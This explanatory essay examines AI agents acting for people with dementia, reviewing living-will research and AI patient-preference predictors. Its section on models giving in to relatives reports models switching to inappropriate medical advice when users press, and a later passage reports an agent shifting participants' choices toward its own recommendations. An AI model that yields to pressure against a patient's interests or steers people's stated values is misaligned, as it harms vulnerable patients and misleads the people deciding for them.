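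One healthy participant had a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid that if she found another lawyer, her son would stop loving her. Several people thought an agent could handle that kind of conflict, because the son could be angry with it instead of with his mother. That seems too hopeful, because a son who controls the agent can tell it to drop the subject.

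Some of the people who wanted the agent to advocate for them also feared it would inform on them. A 71-year-old woman imagined her children asking the bot about her driving, and said it could "rat you out". Ruth may want her daughter to run the agent without reading everything Ruth has told it, so the log should let the attorney see decisions and payments without exposing old conversations.

The study is thin evidence for designing a legal arrangement because it was small and its participants with memory problems were all still well enough to consent. In early trials of the storyboards, people with memory problems disliked the words "AI" and "agent", so the researchers changed them to "bot", which may have made the idea sound more harmless. Still, the wishes of users and carers conflict, and no setting can fully satisfy both, since an agent that defends Ruth's wishes will sometimes have to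 annoy her daughter.

### Models give in to relatives

Current models aren't good at keeping their advice appropriate when a user presses for a worse option. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models as doctors advising simulated users over five rounds of conversation. In 112 cases about older patients, the user was either the patient or the patient's adult child. Some users only asked follow-up questions, while others kept pressing for an option that was worse according to clinical guidance. Another AI judged whether the advice stayed appropriate.

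The researchers counted only cases in which the model had given good advice when asked neutrally. Averaged over seven models, these are the shares that had switched to inappropriate care by the fifth reply:

| Who was talking to the model | Neutral follow-up | Pressing for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 14.5% | 45.3% |
| The adult child | 15.2% | 44.7% |

Pressure roughly tripled the failures, and it made almost no difference who applied it. It should matter, because a patient with capacity may choose a worse treatment for their own reasons, whereas an attorney has to decide by the patient's wishes and interests. When an adult child pressed for the worse option, the models asked what the patient wanted, or suggested finding out, in only about 14 per cent of the replies the researchers examined.

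The size of the effect is uncertain. On a small matched set of conversations, two medical trainees found that pressure raised failures by 17 to 20 percentage points, while the AI judge had found a rise of 47. The simulated relatives also never gave up, whereas real ones often do. When the adult child pressed, failures rose by 59 points for Claude Sonnet 5 but by 6 for Muse Spark 1.3, so giving in isn't inevitable.

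The study measured advice, but Ruth's agent could also act on her daughter's requests, by cancelling an appointment or changing an order. Even with ten years of Ruth's instructions, it may be swayed by whoever is typing. An objection doesn't help if the agent then does what it objected to. In one of the study's examples, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its medical objections but still offered an unnecessary acid-reducing drug for a baby who was spitting up.

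Telling the model to put the patient first helps a little, though the researchers tested this only on children's cases, with parents who pressed for the worse option and also argued from worry, cost or authority. The failure rate by the fifth reply fell from 40 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57 to 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

The timing of the failures may point to a better safeguard. When the adult child pressed, 5.5 per cent of cases had gone wrong at the first reply and 25.5 per cent by the second. So the agent could save its first answer and show it to the attorney again before acting. For bigger decisions, a fresh copy of the model could review the facts and Ruth's recorded wishes without seeing the argument. Neither idea has been tested in a trial yet, but both would take few resources.

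An agent shouldn't resist relatives on principle. They often know things that it doesn't, and money and exhaustion are real constraints.

### Ruth's physiotherapy

Suppose Ruth is now 72 and has moderate dementia. Her daughter holds a registered lasting power of attorney for health and care, and Ruth chose Margaret as reviewer. After a fall, a physiotherapist visits twice a week. Ruth's daughter tells the agent to cancel the visits, saying that her mother hates them and they ruin the morning.

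If Ruth's daughter asked to cancel Ruth's exercises, an agent that was purely a tool would cancel them. An adviser would first reply that stopping the exercises makes another fall more likely, and that two years ago Ruth said she would put up with almost anything to stay on her feet. Then it would offer to ask Ruth. The daughter's next four messages may be angrier and more tired than the first. That would be a good reason to find the daughter some help, but it wouldn't change Ruth's risk of falling.

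The agent asks Ruth on two different days, and both times she says she likes the physiotherapist but can't stand getting up at eight. It offers to move the visits to two o'clock, and her daughter agrees.

If Ruth had said both times that she wanted the visits to stop, the agent should have passed that on, along with what she said two years ago and its own first answer. If Ruth can't make this decision herself, her daughter decides, and she might reasonably end the visits. The agent would then cancel them and leave its objection where Margaret can read it.

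## Why do living wills so often fail?

Ruth's daughter could consider her mother's earlier views because the agent had recorded them. People have signed living wills for the same purpose since the 1970s, with disappointing results.

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, made the best-known case against them. They argued that a living will can work only if five conditions hold:

1. People write one.
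2. They know what they will want.
3. They can state it clearly.
4. The document reaches whoever is deciding.
5. Those people understand it and follow it.

They concluded that none of the five held and that more effort would not change this. They wanted the United States to stop urging everyone to sign a living will and to repeal the 1990 law that makes hospitals tell patients about advance directives. They did not object to powers of attorney, and they could imagine recommending a living will to someone with a clear medical situation, an imminent crisis and strong, specific wishes.

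### Many people don't want one

Fagerlin and Schneider put the share of Americans with a living will at about 18 per cent. Even among dialysis patients who all thought living wills were a good idea, only 35 per cent had one. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 American adults, 31 per cent said they had a living will or advance directive, including most of those aged 70 or over. The actual rise may be smaller, because Pew's question could also cover documents that only name a surrogate. In South Korea, 11 per cent of older adults have completed a directive, according to *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults*.

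Some people put off writing a living will or don't know how to write one, but others would rather leave the decisions to someone else. In two large American hospital studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71 and 78 per cent of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, rather than have their own preferences followed. *Older patients and intensive care* describes a more recent survey in which 73 per cent of respondents would have preferred to delegate decisions about life-sustaining treatment, and 36 per cent had never thought about them.

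An AI agent could easily get most of its users to fill in a living will, but that wouldn't give people who would rather have a relative decide what they want. "Let my daughter decide" is a good instruction, and an agent should offer it as an answer.

### Preferences change

A living will is useful only if the person still wants the same thing when it applies. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a pooled analysis of eleven studies in which an average of 71 per cent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, with results ranging from 57 to 89 per cent across the studies.

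In a small study, eighteen women said before childbirth that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour their preference shifted towards avoiding pain. Afterwards, thinking about their next delivery, they wanted to avoid anaesthesia again. These women could look back and compare their preferences, which someone with advanced dementia can't do.

In 2014 Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed research on whether people's treatment preferences change over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. Seriously ill people changed their minds less than healthy older adults did, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

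Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

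Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. Murali and colleagues treated a patient as unstable after a single change, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. If someone answers four questions, and each answer independently has a 71 per cent chance of staying the same, the chance that all four do is about 25 per cent. So most people can change at least one preference even when most preferences are fairly stable.

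Still, the newer studies caught changes that two interviews a few months apart would miss. Some came with depression, hopelessness or a poor understanding of the illness, so a patient's latest answer isn't always the one to trust. Seventeen of the 25 studies concerned cancer, heart failure or kidney failure, and they provide little evidence about how someone's wishes change over ten years of dementia.

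Fagerlin and Schneider add that people often don't notice that their views have changed, which makes them less likely to update their living wills. An agent that records its user's answers with their dates could point out a change while the user can still explain it.

### The wording affects the answer

In another study Fagerlin and Schneider cite, researchers described the same treatment to 201 older people in different ways. People chose the treatment 12 per cent of the time when the description was negative, 18 per cent when it used wording from a directive already in use, and 30 per cent when it was positive. Over three-quarters changed their minds at least once when only the description changed.

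Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, found that changing one sentence had a similar effect. They asked 167 Japanese adults to imagine that their mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve. When the doctor mentioned that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, 53 per cent agreed to an order not to resuscitate. When the doctor instead mentioned that it might make her suffer more, 79 per cent agreed. In a second experiment the doctor mentioned both possibilities, and it made no significant difference which came first.

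That suggests an easy precaution: describe the benefit and the harm together every time. This precaution matters more for an AI agent than for a doctor, because one company's agent may put the question to millions of people, while a doctor with a slanted way of explaining feeding tubes affects a few hundred patients.

### Vague instructions and missing documents

Schneider used to ask people what their living will said, and they usually answered only, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

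The first living wills were so general that doctors couldn't tell when they applied. Drafters replaced them with questionnaires too long for most people to follow. Some then turned to "values histories", which record a person's general beliefs so that others can work out which treatments the person would want. Fagerlin and Schneider doubted that anyone could draw useful conclusions from these. The next section discusses whether AI can.

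Even a clear document may not reach the hospital. One team checked the charts of 182 patients who had completed a directive before admission. Only 26 per cent of the charts recorded the directive accurately, and 16 per cent contained the form. In another study, 35 per cent of nursing home residents who moved to hospital had their living will with them.

Hospitals can record a patient's wishes incorrectly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed preferences only 30 per cent of the time.

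### People don't always follow them

Fagerlin and Schneider found little evidence that living wills changed treatment. In one study, patients with and without directives had similar tests, operations and lengths of stay. In another, a quarter of patients received care inconsistent with their living wills.

Doctors rarely set out to defy a living will, but Joan Teno and colleagues found that doctors and families didn't think a directive applied until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then they would probably have stopped treatment anyway. Doctors also followed some instructions more readily than others. In one survey, all of them would follow a directive to withhold resuscitation, but only 80 per cent would follow one to withhold antibiotics, and only 13 per cent one to withhold pain relief.

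In October 2026 Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* on how dementia affects these decisions. Nearly 6,000 American adults each judged two patients, one with dementia and one without. Both patients were 85, unconscious in hospital with a sudden, severe illness, and had already depended on others for daily care. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had a directive and what it requested.

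Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, reports how often people recommended life-sustaining treatment:

| Directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Asked for life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Asked for comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that people were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend treatment for a patient with dementia, even when the directive asked for it. The raw figures in the table differ by 25 points, so the published estimate probably adjusts for other details of the cases.

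The directive raised recommendations for treatment by about 25 points for patients with dementia and 27 for the others. But people were so much less willing to treat someone with dementia to begin with that, even with a written request, they still recommended treatment less often for those patients.

When the patient had dementia, people followed a directive for comfort care about 92 per cent of the time, but a directive for treatment 41 per cent of the time. So a living will works better for avoiding treatment than for getting it. Anyone who wants to be kept alive with dementia should say explicitly that they have thought about dementia and still want treatment.

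These were quick judgments about invented patients. The descriptions didn't give the chance of survival, the severity of the dementia or the patient's quality of life, all of which a real family would ask about. Participants who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, which seems to be an earlier version of the same study, reports that participants relied on their own preferences when the patient's were unclear. Participants also chose unwanted treatment for patients without dementia, so their mistakes included both overtreatment and undertreatment.

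### Trials of advance care planning

Many doctors now see the living will as one possible result of advance care planning, in which patients, relatives and staff talk about future care. In randomised trials, this planning reliably improves relatives' knowledge and patients' records, but the evidence that it improves patients' care is weak.

In *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning*, Hickman, Stump and colleagues (2025) studied 132 American nursing homes and trained existing staff in some of them to hold advance care planning conversations. Over a year, residents with dementia went to hospital about 9 per cent less often in the homes with trained staff, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 21 per cent less often to 5 per cent more.

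Only 21 per cent of the residents with dementia in those homes had a planning conversation. To lower the homes' overall rate of hospital visits by even 9 per cent, the conversations would have had to cut visits by over 40 per cent among the residents who had one. The trial is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to fit these conversations into a nursing home than of whether they work.

*Evidenzlage zu Advance Care Planning bei Menschen mit Demenz* (Rühl, Baumgartner and Kolominsky-Rabas, 2025) reviewed seven smaller trials in dementia. Relatives learned more about resuscitation, ventilators and feeding tubes. In a Northern Irish trial, they felt less torn about decisions. In an American trial of an 18-minute video and a structured discussion, nursing homes had recorded goals of care for 95 per cent of residents after nine months, compared with 52 per cent in the comparison homes.

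Hospital admissions were about half as common in the video group, while the difference in the Northern Irish trial could have been due to chance. Relatives' satisfaction with care improved in one of those trials but not the other. In a Dutch trial, training family doctors led to more planning conversations, but no significant improvement in patients' quality of life, relatives' competence as carers or costs.

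Trials in other illnesses have also increased documentation, including among older patients with advanced cancer (NIH Collaboratory, *Video Decision Aid and Clinician Communication Training Boost Advance Care Planning*, 2025).

### The defenders' reply

Some defenses of living wills date from before 2004. The legal scholar Norman Cantor acknowledged doubts about whether directives worked but still thought them important. The doctor Linda Emanuel argued that living wills help doctors and patients talk about dying. Fagerlin and Schneider answered her with a study of recorded conversations in which experienced doctors discussed directives with their patients. The typical conversation lasted under six minutes, and the doctor spoke for about four.

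Defenders of living wills gained stronger evidence in 2010, when Maria Silveira and colleagues published a study of 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who had died. Of those who needed a treatment decision near the end and couldn't make it, about two-thirds had a directive, far more than in the general population. Comfort care was given to 97 per cent of those who had asked for it, and limited treatment to 83 per cent. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five received it. The information came from relatives after the death, and some patients would have received comfort care without a directive.

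In the same year Karen Detering and colleagues reported a trial of 309 older hospital patients in Melbourne. Trained staff helped half of them with planning. Of the 56 who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 86 per cent in the planning group and 30 per cent in the other. Relatives in the planning group also had less stress, anxiety and depression. But these 56 patients had capacity when they joined and died soon afterwards, so their wishes had little time to go out of date.

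Today's defenders emphasize the process more than the form. UCSF's *Rebecca Sudore Co-Authors JAMA Commentary on Advancing Equitable Care Planning* describes a 2026 article that calls for making conversations and documents part of routine care. It cites research suggesting that planning tailored to Black communities can reduce disparities.

Fagerlin and Schneider's conclusion that living wills don't affect treatment is too broad. It is better supported for healthy people who sign a standard form and put it in a drawer.

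### Repairs

Fagerlin and Schneider's solution was to appoint a surrogate. Choosing a person is easier than choosing treatments, and the surrogate will know the medical facts when the decision comes. However, in one study, someone other than the patient's appointed surrogate made the decisions in 30 of 39 cases. The 2026 experiment also suggests that surrogates may follow their own preferences, so it helps to choose someone who broadly agrees with you. University of Michigan's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* reports that researchers particularly urge people to name a surrogate in states such as Michigan, where the law doesn't supply one automatically.

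Another remedy is to hold the conversation more than once. In *Optimizing Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, van der Steen, Van den Block and colleagues (2025) surveyed 107 experts from 33 countries, who agreed that staff should offer planning around the time of diagnosis, involve the family and raise end-of-life questions later. The experts estimated that covering everything would take about four conversations. More than 80 per cent endorsed completing an advance directive, but it was still among the elements with the least support. Some doubted that ordinary services could manage so much, and the low take-up in the nursing home trial suggests they were right.

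The third repair is a form written for dementia. Such a form partly answers the objection that people can't plan for an unknown illness, because someone with an early diagnosis knows roughly what is coming. In 2017 the doctor Barak Gaster and colleagues published a form that describes mild, moderate and severe dementia and lets people choose a goal of care for each stage. They can ask for everything that might prolong life, for treatment without resuscitation or a ventilator, for care only where they live, or for comfort alone.

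Compassion & Choices' *Dementia Values and Priorities Tool* covers common changes as dementia progresses and produces a document to add to an existing directive. The organisation recommends reviewing a directive every year, and after a bereavement, a divorce, a new diagnosis, a decline in health or the start of a new decade of life. An agent would know about most of these events. Compassion & Choices also campaigns for legal assisted dying, and the wording of questions can strongly affect the answers, so someone with no stake in the answers should check the questions in any form an agent uses.

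### Ruth fills in a form

Suppose Ruth is 71, has recently learned that she has mild dementia, and can still make decisions about her future care. The agent takes her through a form like Gaster's over several mornings. For moderate dementia, she chooses to receive care only where she lives. The following week, the agent asks what she would want if she had pneumonia and three days of hospital treatment would probably cure it. She says of course she would go to hospital.

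The agent should show Ruth both answers and ask which she means. If she can't say, it should keep both, in her words and with the dates, and tell her that her daughter may have to decide. A language model could easily merge the answers into one polished paragraph, but it shouldn't, because that would hide the confusion that a muddled form makes visible, and a doctor would have no reason to ask questions.

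Ruth also has to make a legally binding refusal herself, because telling the agent isn't enough. In England, her refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if her life is at risk.

| Condition | Does an AI agent fix the problem? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People write one | Removes part of it | The agent can raise the subject, draft the form and remind the user to sign it in front of a witness. Some people will still prefer to leave the decision to others. |
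| They know what they will want | Leaves it | The agent can ask repeatedly and point out changes while the user has capacity. It can't show them what living with severe dementia will be like. |
| They can state it | Removes much of it, but can make it worse | The agent can ask follow-up questions in plain language. It can also steer the answers through its wording, or make confused wishes look clear. |
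| The document is at hand | Removes most of it | The agent can send the document to a hospital within minutes, provided that the hospital knows about the agent and the account is still open. |
| Others follow it | Leaves it, and may make it worse | The agent can show a surrogate or doctor what the person wrote, but their own views still affect the decision. If the agent gives in to a persistent relative, it may help them get round the document. |

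## Can a record of someone's values tell an AI what they would choose?

An AI can use a record of someone's values to predict their choices, but only roughly. In the larger tests, AI models correctly predicted about 70 per cent of people's treatment choices, about as well as relatives do. Two small studies report more than 80 per cent, but in one of them some people changed their minds to match the AI. A good record is still worth making, because the person deciding for Ruth can read it whether or not an AI uses it.

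### How often relatives guess right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reviews 16 studies of how well surrogates know what patients want. Researchers described imaginary illnesses to patients, asked which treatments they would want, and then asked each patient's surrogate to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

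Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no better than next of kin at guessing which treatments the patients would want, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve the guesses. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives.

Results for dementia are similar. In the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100. But one of those studies, from 1994, found that surrogates guessed considerably better if they had discussed the patient's preferences, so the evidence on whether talking helps is mixed.

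Some surrogates decide based on what would be good for the patient rather than trying to guess what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### Predicting from what similar people want

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and surrogates judging the same scenarios were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are above surrogates' overall accuracy of 68 per cent, probably because these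 scenarios were easier than the rest.

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned a more detailed version based on a survey of 110 to 130 questions, given to a representative sample of adults. Most would cover the person's background, health, religion, values and experience of illness. The rest would cover general goals of care and choices in 10 to 20 scenarios, which would specify how impaired the person was, how burdensome the treatment was, and how likely each outcome was. A clinician would then enter a patient's characteristics and situation, and the model would estimate which treatment the patient would most likely prefer.

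The information entered could be wrong. For example, a relative might describe the patient as religious because the relative is religious. In a companion paper, *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions* (2014), Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. It could be a discussion aid, a default that the surrogate could overrule, or a stronger default that doctors would follow unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

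*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such models built with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

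A population model is wrong mostly about people with unusual views. Suppose 70 per cent of women like Ruth would refuse a feeding tube. A model that predicts refusal for all of them is right for 70 per cent of them and wrong for every woman who would want the tube.

### Predicting from a person's own words

Critics of population models objected that a patient's age and education aren't the patient's reasons for their choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing a model for each patient. Developers would further train (fine-tune) a language model on that person's emails, posts, medical records and purchases. They could also use the person's responses to questionnaires and to games that force trade-offs. After the person lost capacity, they could add answers from relatives.

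The model would estimate which treatment the person would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences were. Earp and colleagues call it a "digital psychological twin". *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, they had not yet finished and formally tested a prototype.

The most relevant evidence comes from simpler tests. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of each patient's choices between two cancer treatments, which differed in expected survival, side effects and cost, and asked it to predict that patient's other choices. It was right 53 per cent of the time with five examples, barely better than chance, 64 per cent with ten, and about 70 per cent with 28. The 50 patients were synthetic,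 though the researchers generated them from real patients' answers.

Supporters of personal predictors often cite a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched about 69 per cent of participants' answers to a general social survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own answers. The usual headline figure of 85 per cent is the first number divided by the second.

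In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's moral choices about who should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict the person's other choices. The examples barely improved their predictions. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 choices got 82 per cent of the others right, or 76 per cent when people could also answer that they were undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

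Newer models may do better, but a company shouldn't assume that putting Ruth's past choices in a prompt will let a model predict what she would choose. It should check that the examples improve the predictions.

### Agents trained by the person they will speak for

Sim and colleagues' AI proxy, ACPAgent, learned from people while they used it. Each of the 15 participants told it which activities and goals of care mattered most to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and expense they would accept in order to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. The agent's instructions for the next scenario included their latest answers but not those from earlier scenarios.

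Sim and colleagues report that the agent matched participants' own first choice in 56 of 75 decisions, or 74.7 per cent. Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of the decisions, or 86.7 per cent, after reading its reasoning.

According to their record of every decision, a rule that recommended resuscitation for everyone in the first two scenarios and for no one in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 first choices. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but its result suggests that the agent gained little from knowing about the individual. The agent also did not clearly improve with training. It differed from the participants three times in the first round, seven times in the third and three times in the last, although the scenarios also became harder.

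In August 2026 another team reported on an agent trained on people's answers to dilemmas. The agent correctly predicted 81.7 per cent of their choices, while their surrogates predicted 55.0 per cent, but the test involved only 12 pairs of people and surrogates.

The small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty, particularly because five answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of five people. The table gives 95 per cent ranges under two extreme assumptions, one that every answer is independent and the other that the agent gets all of a person's answers right or all wrong. The true range should be somewhere between the two. The ranges for the August agent are based on the assumption of five decisions per pair, which fits the published percentages.

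| Test | People | Result | Range if answers are independent | Range if each person's answers go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPAgent, matching first choices | 15 | 74.7% | 64–83% | 49–90% |
| ACPAgent, agreement after people read its reasons | 15 | 86.7% | 77–93% | 62–96% |
| Dilemma-trained agent | 12 | 81.7% | 70–89% | 53–95% |
| Surrogates in the same test | 12 | 55.0% | 42–67% | 29–78% |

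The dilemma-trained agent probably beat those 12 surrogates, but they did worse than the usual 68 per cent, perhaps because the dilemmas were hard. A study with several hundred pairs would show whether the advantage is real and how large it is.

### When the agent changes the person's mind

ACPAgent's recommendation differed from the person's first choice 19 times. In nine of those cases, or 12 per cent of all decisions, the person changed their choice to match the recommendation. So an agent that helps Ruth record her values could also be changing them.

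Kenny Choo, who led the study, told Asia Research News that high agreement could mean the agent had captured people's values, but it could also mean that people had given in, trusted the machine too much or used an agreeable model. One participant said the agent gave her the words for what she was feeling. Choo thinks this is also the biggest risk, because people who adopt a model's phrasing may adopt its position too.

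Changing someone's mind can be reasonable. For example, a patient might sensibly accept treatment after a doctor points out that most people recover from a particular infection. To check whether Ruth was persuaded or only agreed out of politeness or fatigue, the agent could ask her the same question a month later without repeating its argument. If she gives the new answer again and can explain it, it probably reflects her own view.

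Sim and colleagues could detect the changes only because participants had to choose before they saw the recommendation. If an agent opens with "Most people in your position would prefer comfort care," there is no earlier choice to compare with the one the person then makes.

### Is a personal predictor ever useful?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that P4s, the personalised predictors that Earp and colleagues proposed, face a dilemma. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence about the decision, the family can read them and doesn't need a prediction. If they don't, the model relies on general patterns in its training data and presents the result in the patient's style. The family can't easily tell whether a prediction is based on the patient's messages or on those general patterns.

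Fine-tuning also removes context. A joke Ruth made in 2009 and a remark she made after her husband's funeral both become training text, without the date or the person she was talking to. Marchegiani proposes that the AI instead search for relevant statements and quote them with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

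The dilemma has a gap, because some evidence is useful only in combination. In the kidney study, no single choice among a person's 20 settled the next case, but a simple model could find the pattern in them. Ruth may never have written about dialysis but may have made forty choices between comfort and a longer life. A trained model could find a pattern in those choices that her daughter would miss.

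But this applies to structured choices, and nobody has shown that it works with old emails. For most families, Marchegiani's search tool looks like the better option. It has to determine which statements are relevant and what they support, so Ruth's daughter should be able to see the conversation around each statement and run her own searches.

### Changing preferences limit any prediction

Even if a predictor is right about what Ruth wants today, it can be wrong about what she will want when the decision has to be made. If about 71 per cent of preferences stay the same, as in the pooled analysis that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, a perfect record of today's yes-or-no answers would match only about 71 per cent of her later ones. A predictor that got 80 per cent of today's answers right would match about 63 per cent of the later ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to her changes of mind.

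*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that human surrogates face the same limit. This limit is a reason to keep asking Ruth while she can answer. It also means that a test in which people answer and the AI predicts on the same day will overstate how well the AI would do years later.

Testing a predictor on someone who has already lost capacity is harder because the person can't confirm the answer, and if they recover, the illness may have changed what they think. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, and comparing the predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

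### Models have their own leanings

Two models given the same patient may disagree because one generally favours more treatment. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that models differed in how aggressively they would treat by default and in how closely they followed the patient's stated values. The experiment used a few cases, one about cancer and the rest about heart disease, so it can't show how any model would treat patients in general.

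ACPAgent may have leaned towards treatment too. In 13 of the 19 cases where it differed from the participant's first choice, it recommended resuscitation and the participant had refused it. With so few cases, that could be chance.

Small differences in a prompt can also change a model's answer, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest combining the answers to several versions of the prompt, but this won't remove a bias that all the answers share.

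A company can test a model for leanings by giving it invented patients who are identical except for their values. If the advice barely changes when the patient's wishes are reversed, it reflects the model's leanings rather than the patient's values. The company should repeat the test whenever it replaces the model, since an update could change the agent's account of what Ruth wanted.

### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

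Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ruth, a retired teacher of 72, would refuse an operation, from the fact that most people like her would refuse it. Some philosophers think that following this prediction would give Ruth what she wants without respecting her autonomy, because being a retired teacher isn't her reason for refusing. On the strongest version of this view, surrogates should use only reasons and evidence that the patient would have used.

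Earp and colleagues reply that a model trained on Ruth's own words would come closer to her reasons. They now agree with their critics that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and that a patient's explicit decision ranks above a prediction. People also have preferences about who decides for them. If a patient wanted her daughter to choose, letting a model choose goes against her wishes, even if the model is more accurate than her daughter.

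Some commentators have suggested using the predictor to draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity, a good compromise that Earp and colleagues welcome. Ruth could read "You would refuse a ventilator", correct it, and sign the version she agrees with. The directive would be her decision, though the agent should ask for her answer before showing her the prediction.

According to *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, a very accurate predictor might leave relatives and doctors morally or even legally obliged to follow it when they think another choice would be better for the patient. Even a perfect prediction of what Ruth would have chosen would not settle how much authority that choice should have, which the next section discusses.

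In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of predictors. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests and did not need one. Many of the 26 thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

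### Predictions as evidence of best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose a less ambitious use of AI predictions, which is to help doctors judge a patient's best interests. Critics say that data about other people is the wrong basis for working out what this patient would have chosen. Weissglass and colleagues accept a very strong version of that objection for the sake of argument, but point out that the best-interests standard doesn't depend on knowing the patient's choice. Intensive care doctors often have to apply this standard because they know little about the patient. Predictions could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent.

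They also see this as a relatively uncontroversial setting in which to develop predictors and find out how well they work.

The proposal makes most sense for an unconscious patient with no family. Doctors have to rely on some idea of what most people would want, and a survey of thousands of people is better evidence than one doctor's impression. In England the prediction would be one piece of evidence in the best-interests decision, alongside anything the patient had said or done.

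Whether a model can tell what a person with dementia would choose depends on whose preferences it learned. Most people who answer surveys don't have dementia, and in the experiment by Nicholas and colleagues, people were much less willing to recommend life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia than for one without it. A model trained on such answers could make a common fear of dementia look like neutral evidence that patients with dementia are better off without treatment. Doctors should see who the respondents were and how many disagreed with the majority.

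### What a good record contains

The most useful addition to a list of someone's choices is the reasons for them. Knowing only that Ruth is vegetarian doesn't help her daughter much. If Ruth avoids meat because she thinks killing animals is wrong, her daughter might keep it off her plate even when Ruth no longer remembers why. If Ruth gave up meat because it upset her stomach, a piece of chicken matters much less.

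Reasons seem to help AI models too. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, three experts rated how well a model's treatment advice reflected the values of simulated patients. The average rating was 3.58 out of 5, and ratings were highest when the values were written as short free-text narratives. But a life story alone probably isn't enough, because the study of life-story narratives found that they didn't adequately predict end-of-life choices. The record needs both a few specific decisions and the reasons for them.

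Each entry should also show how the agent got the answer. An entry about Ruth's instruction never to move her to a care home might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, when Ruth was 67 |
| Question | "Is there anywhere you wouldn't want to live?" |
| Ruth's words | "A care home. Mum sat in a corridor all day and nobody spoke to her." |
| Agent's interpretation | Ruth may be more afraid of neglect than of leaving her house. |
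| Ruth's correction | Partly right. She would also miss her garden. |

If Ruth can no longer live safely at home, this entry will help her daughter far more than "no care homes" would. Her daughter can look for a care home with a garden and visit on an ordinary afternoon to see whether the staff talk to the residents.

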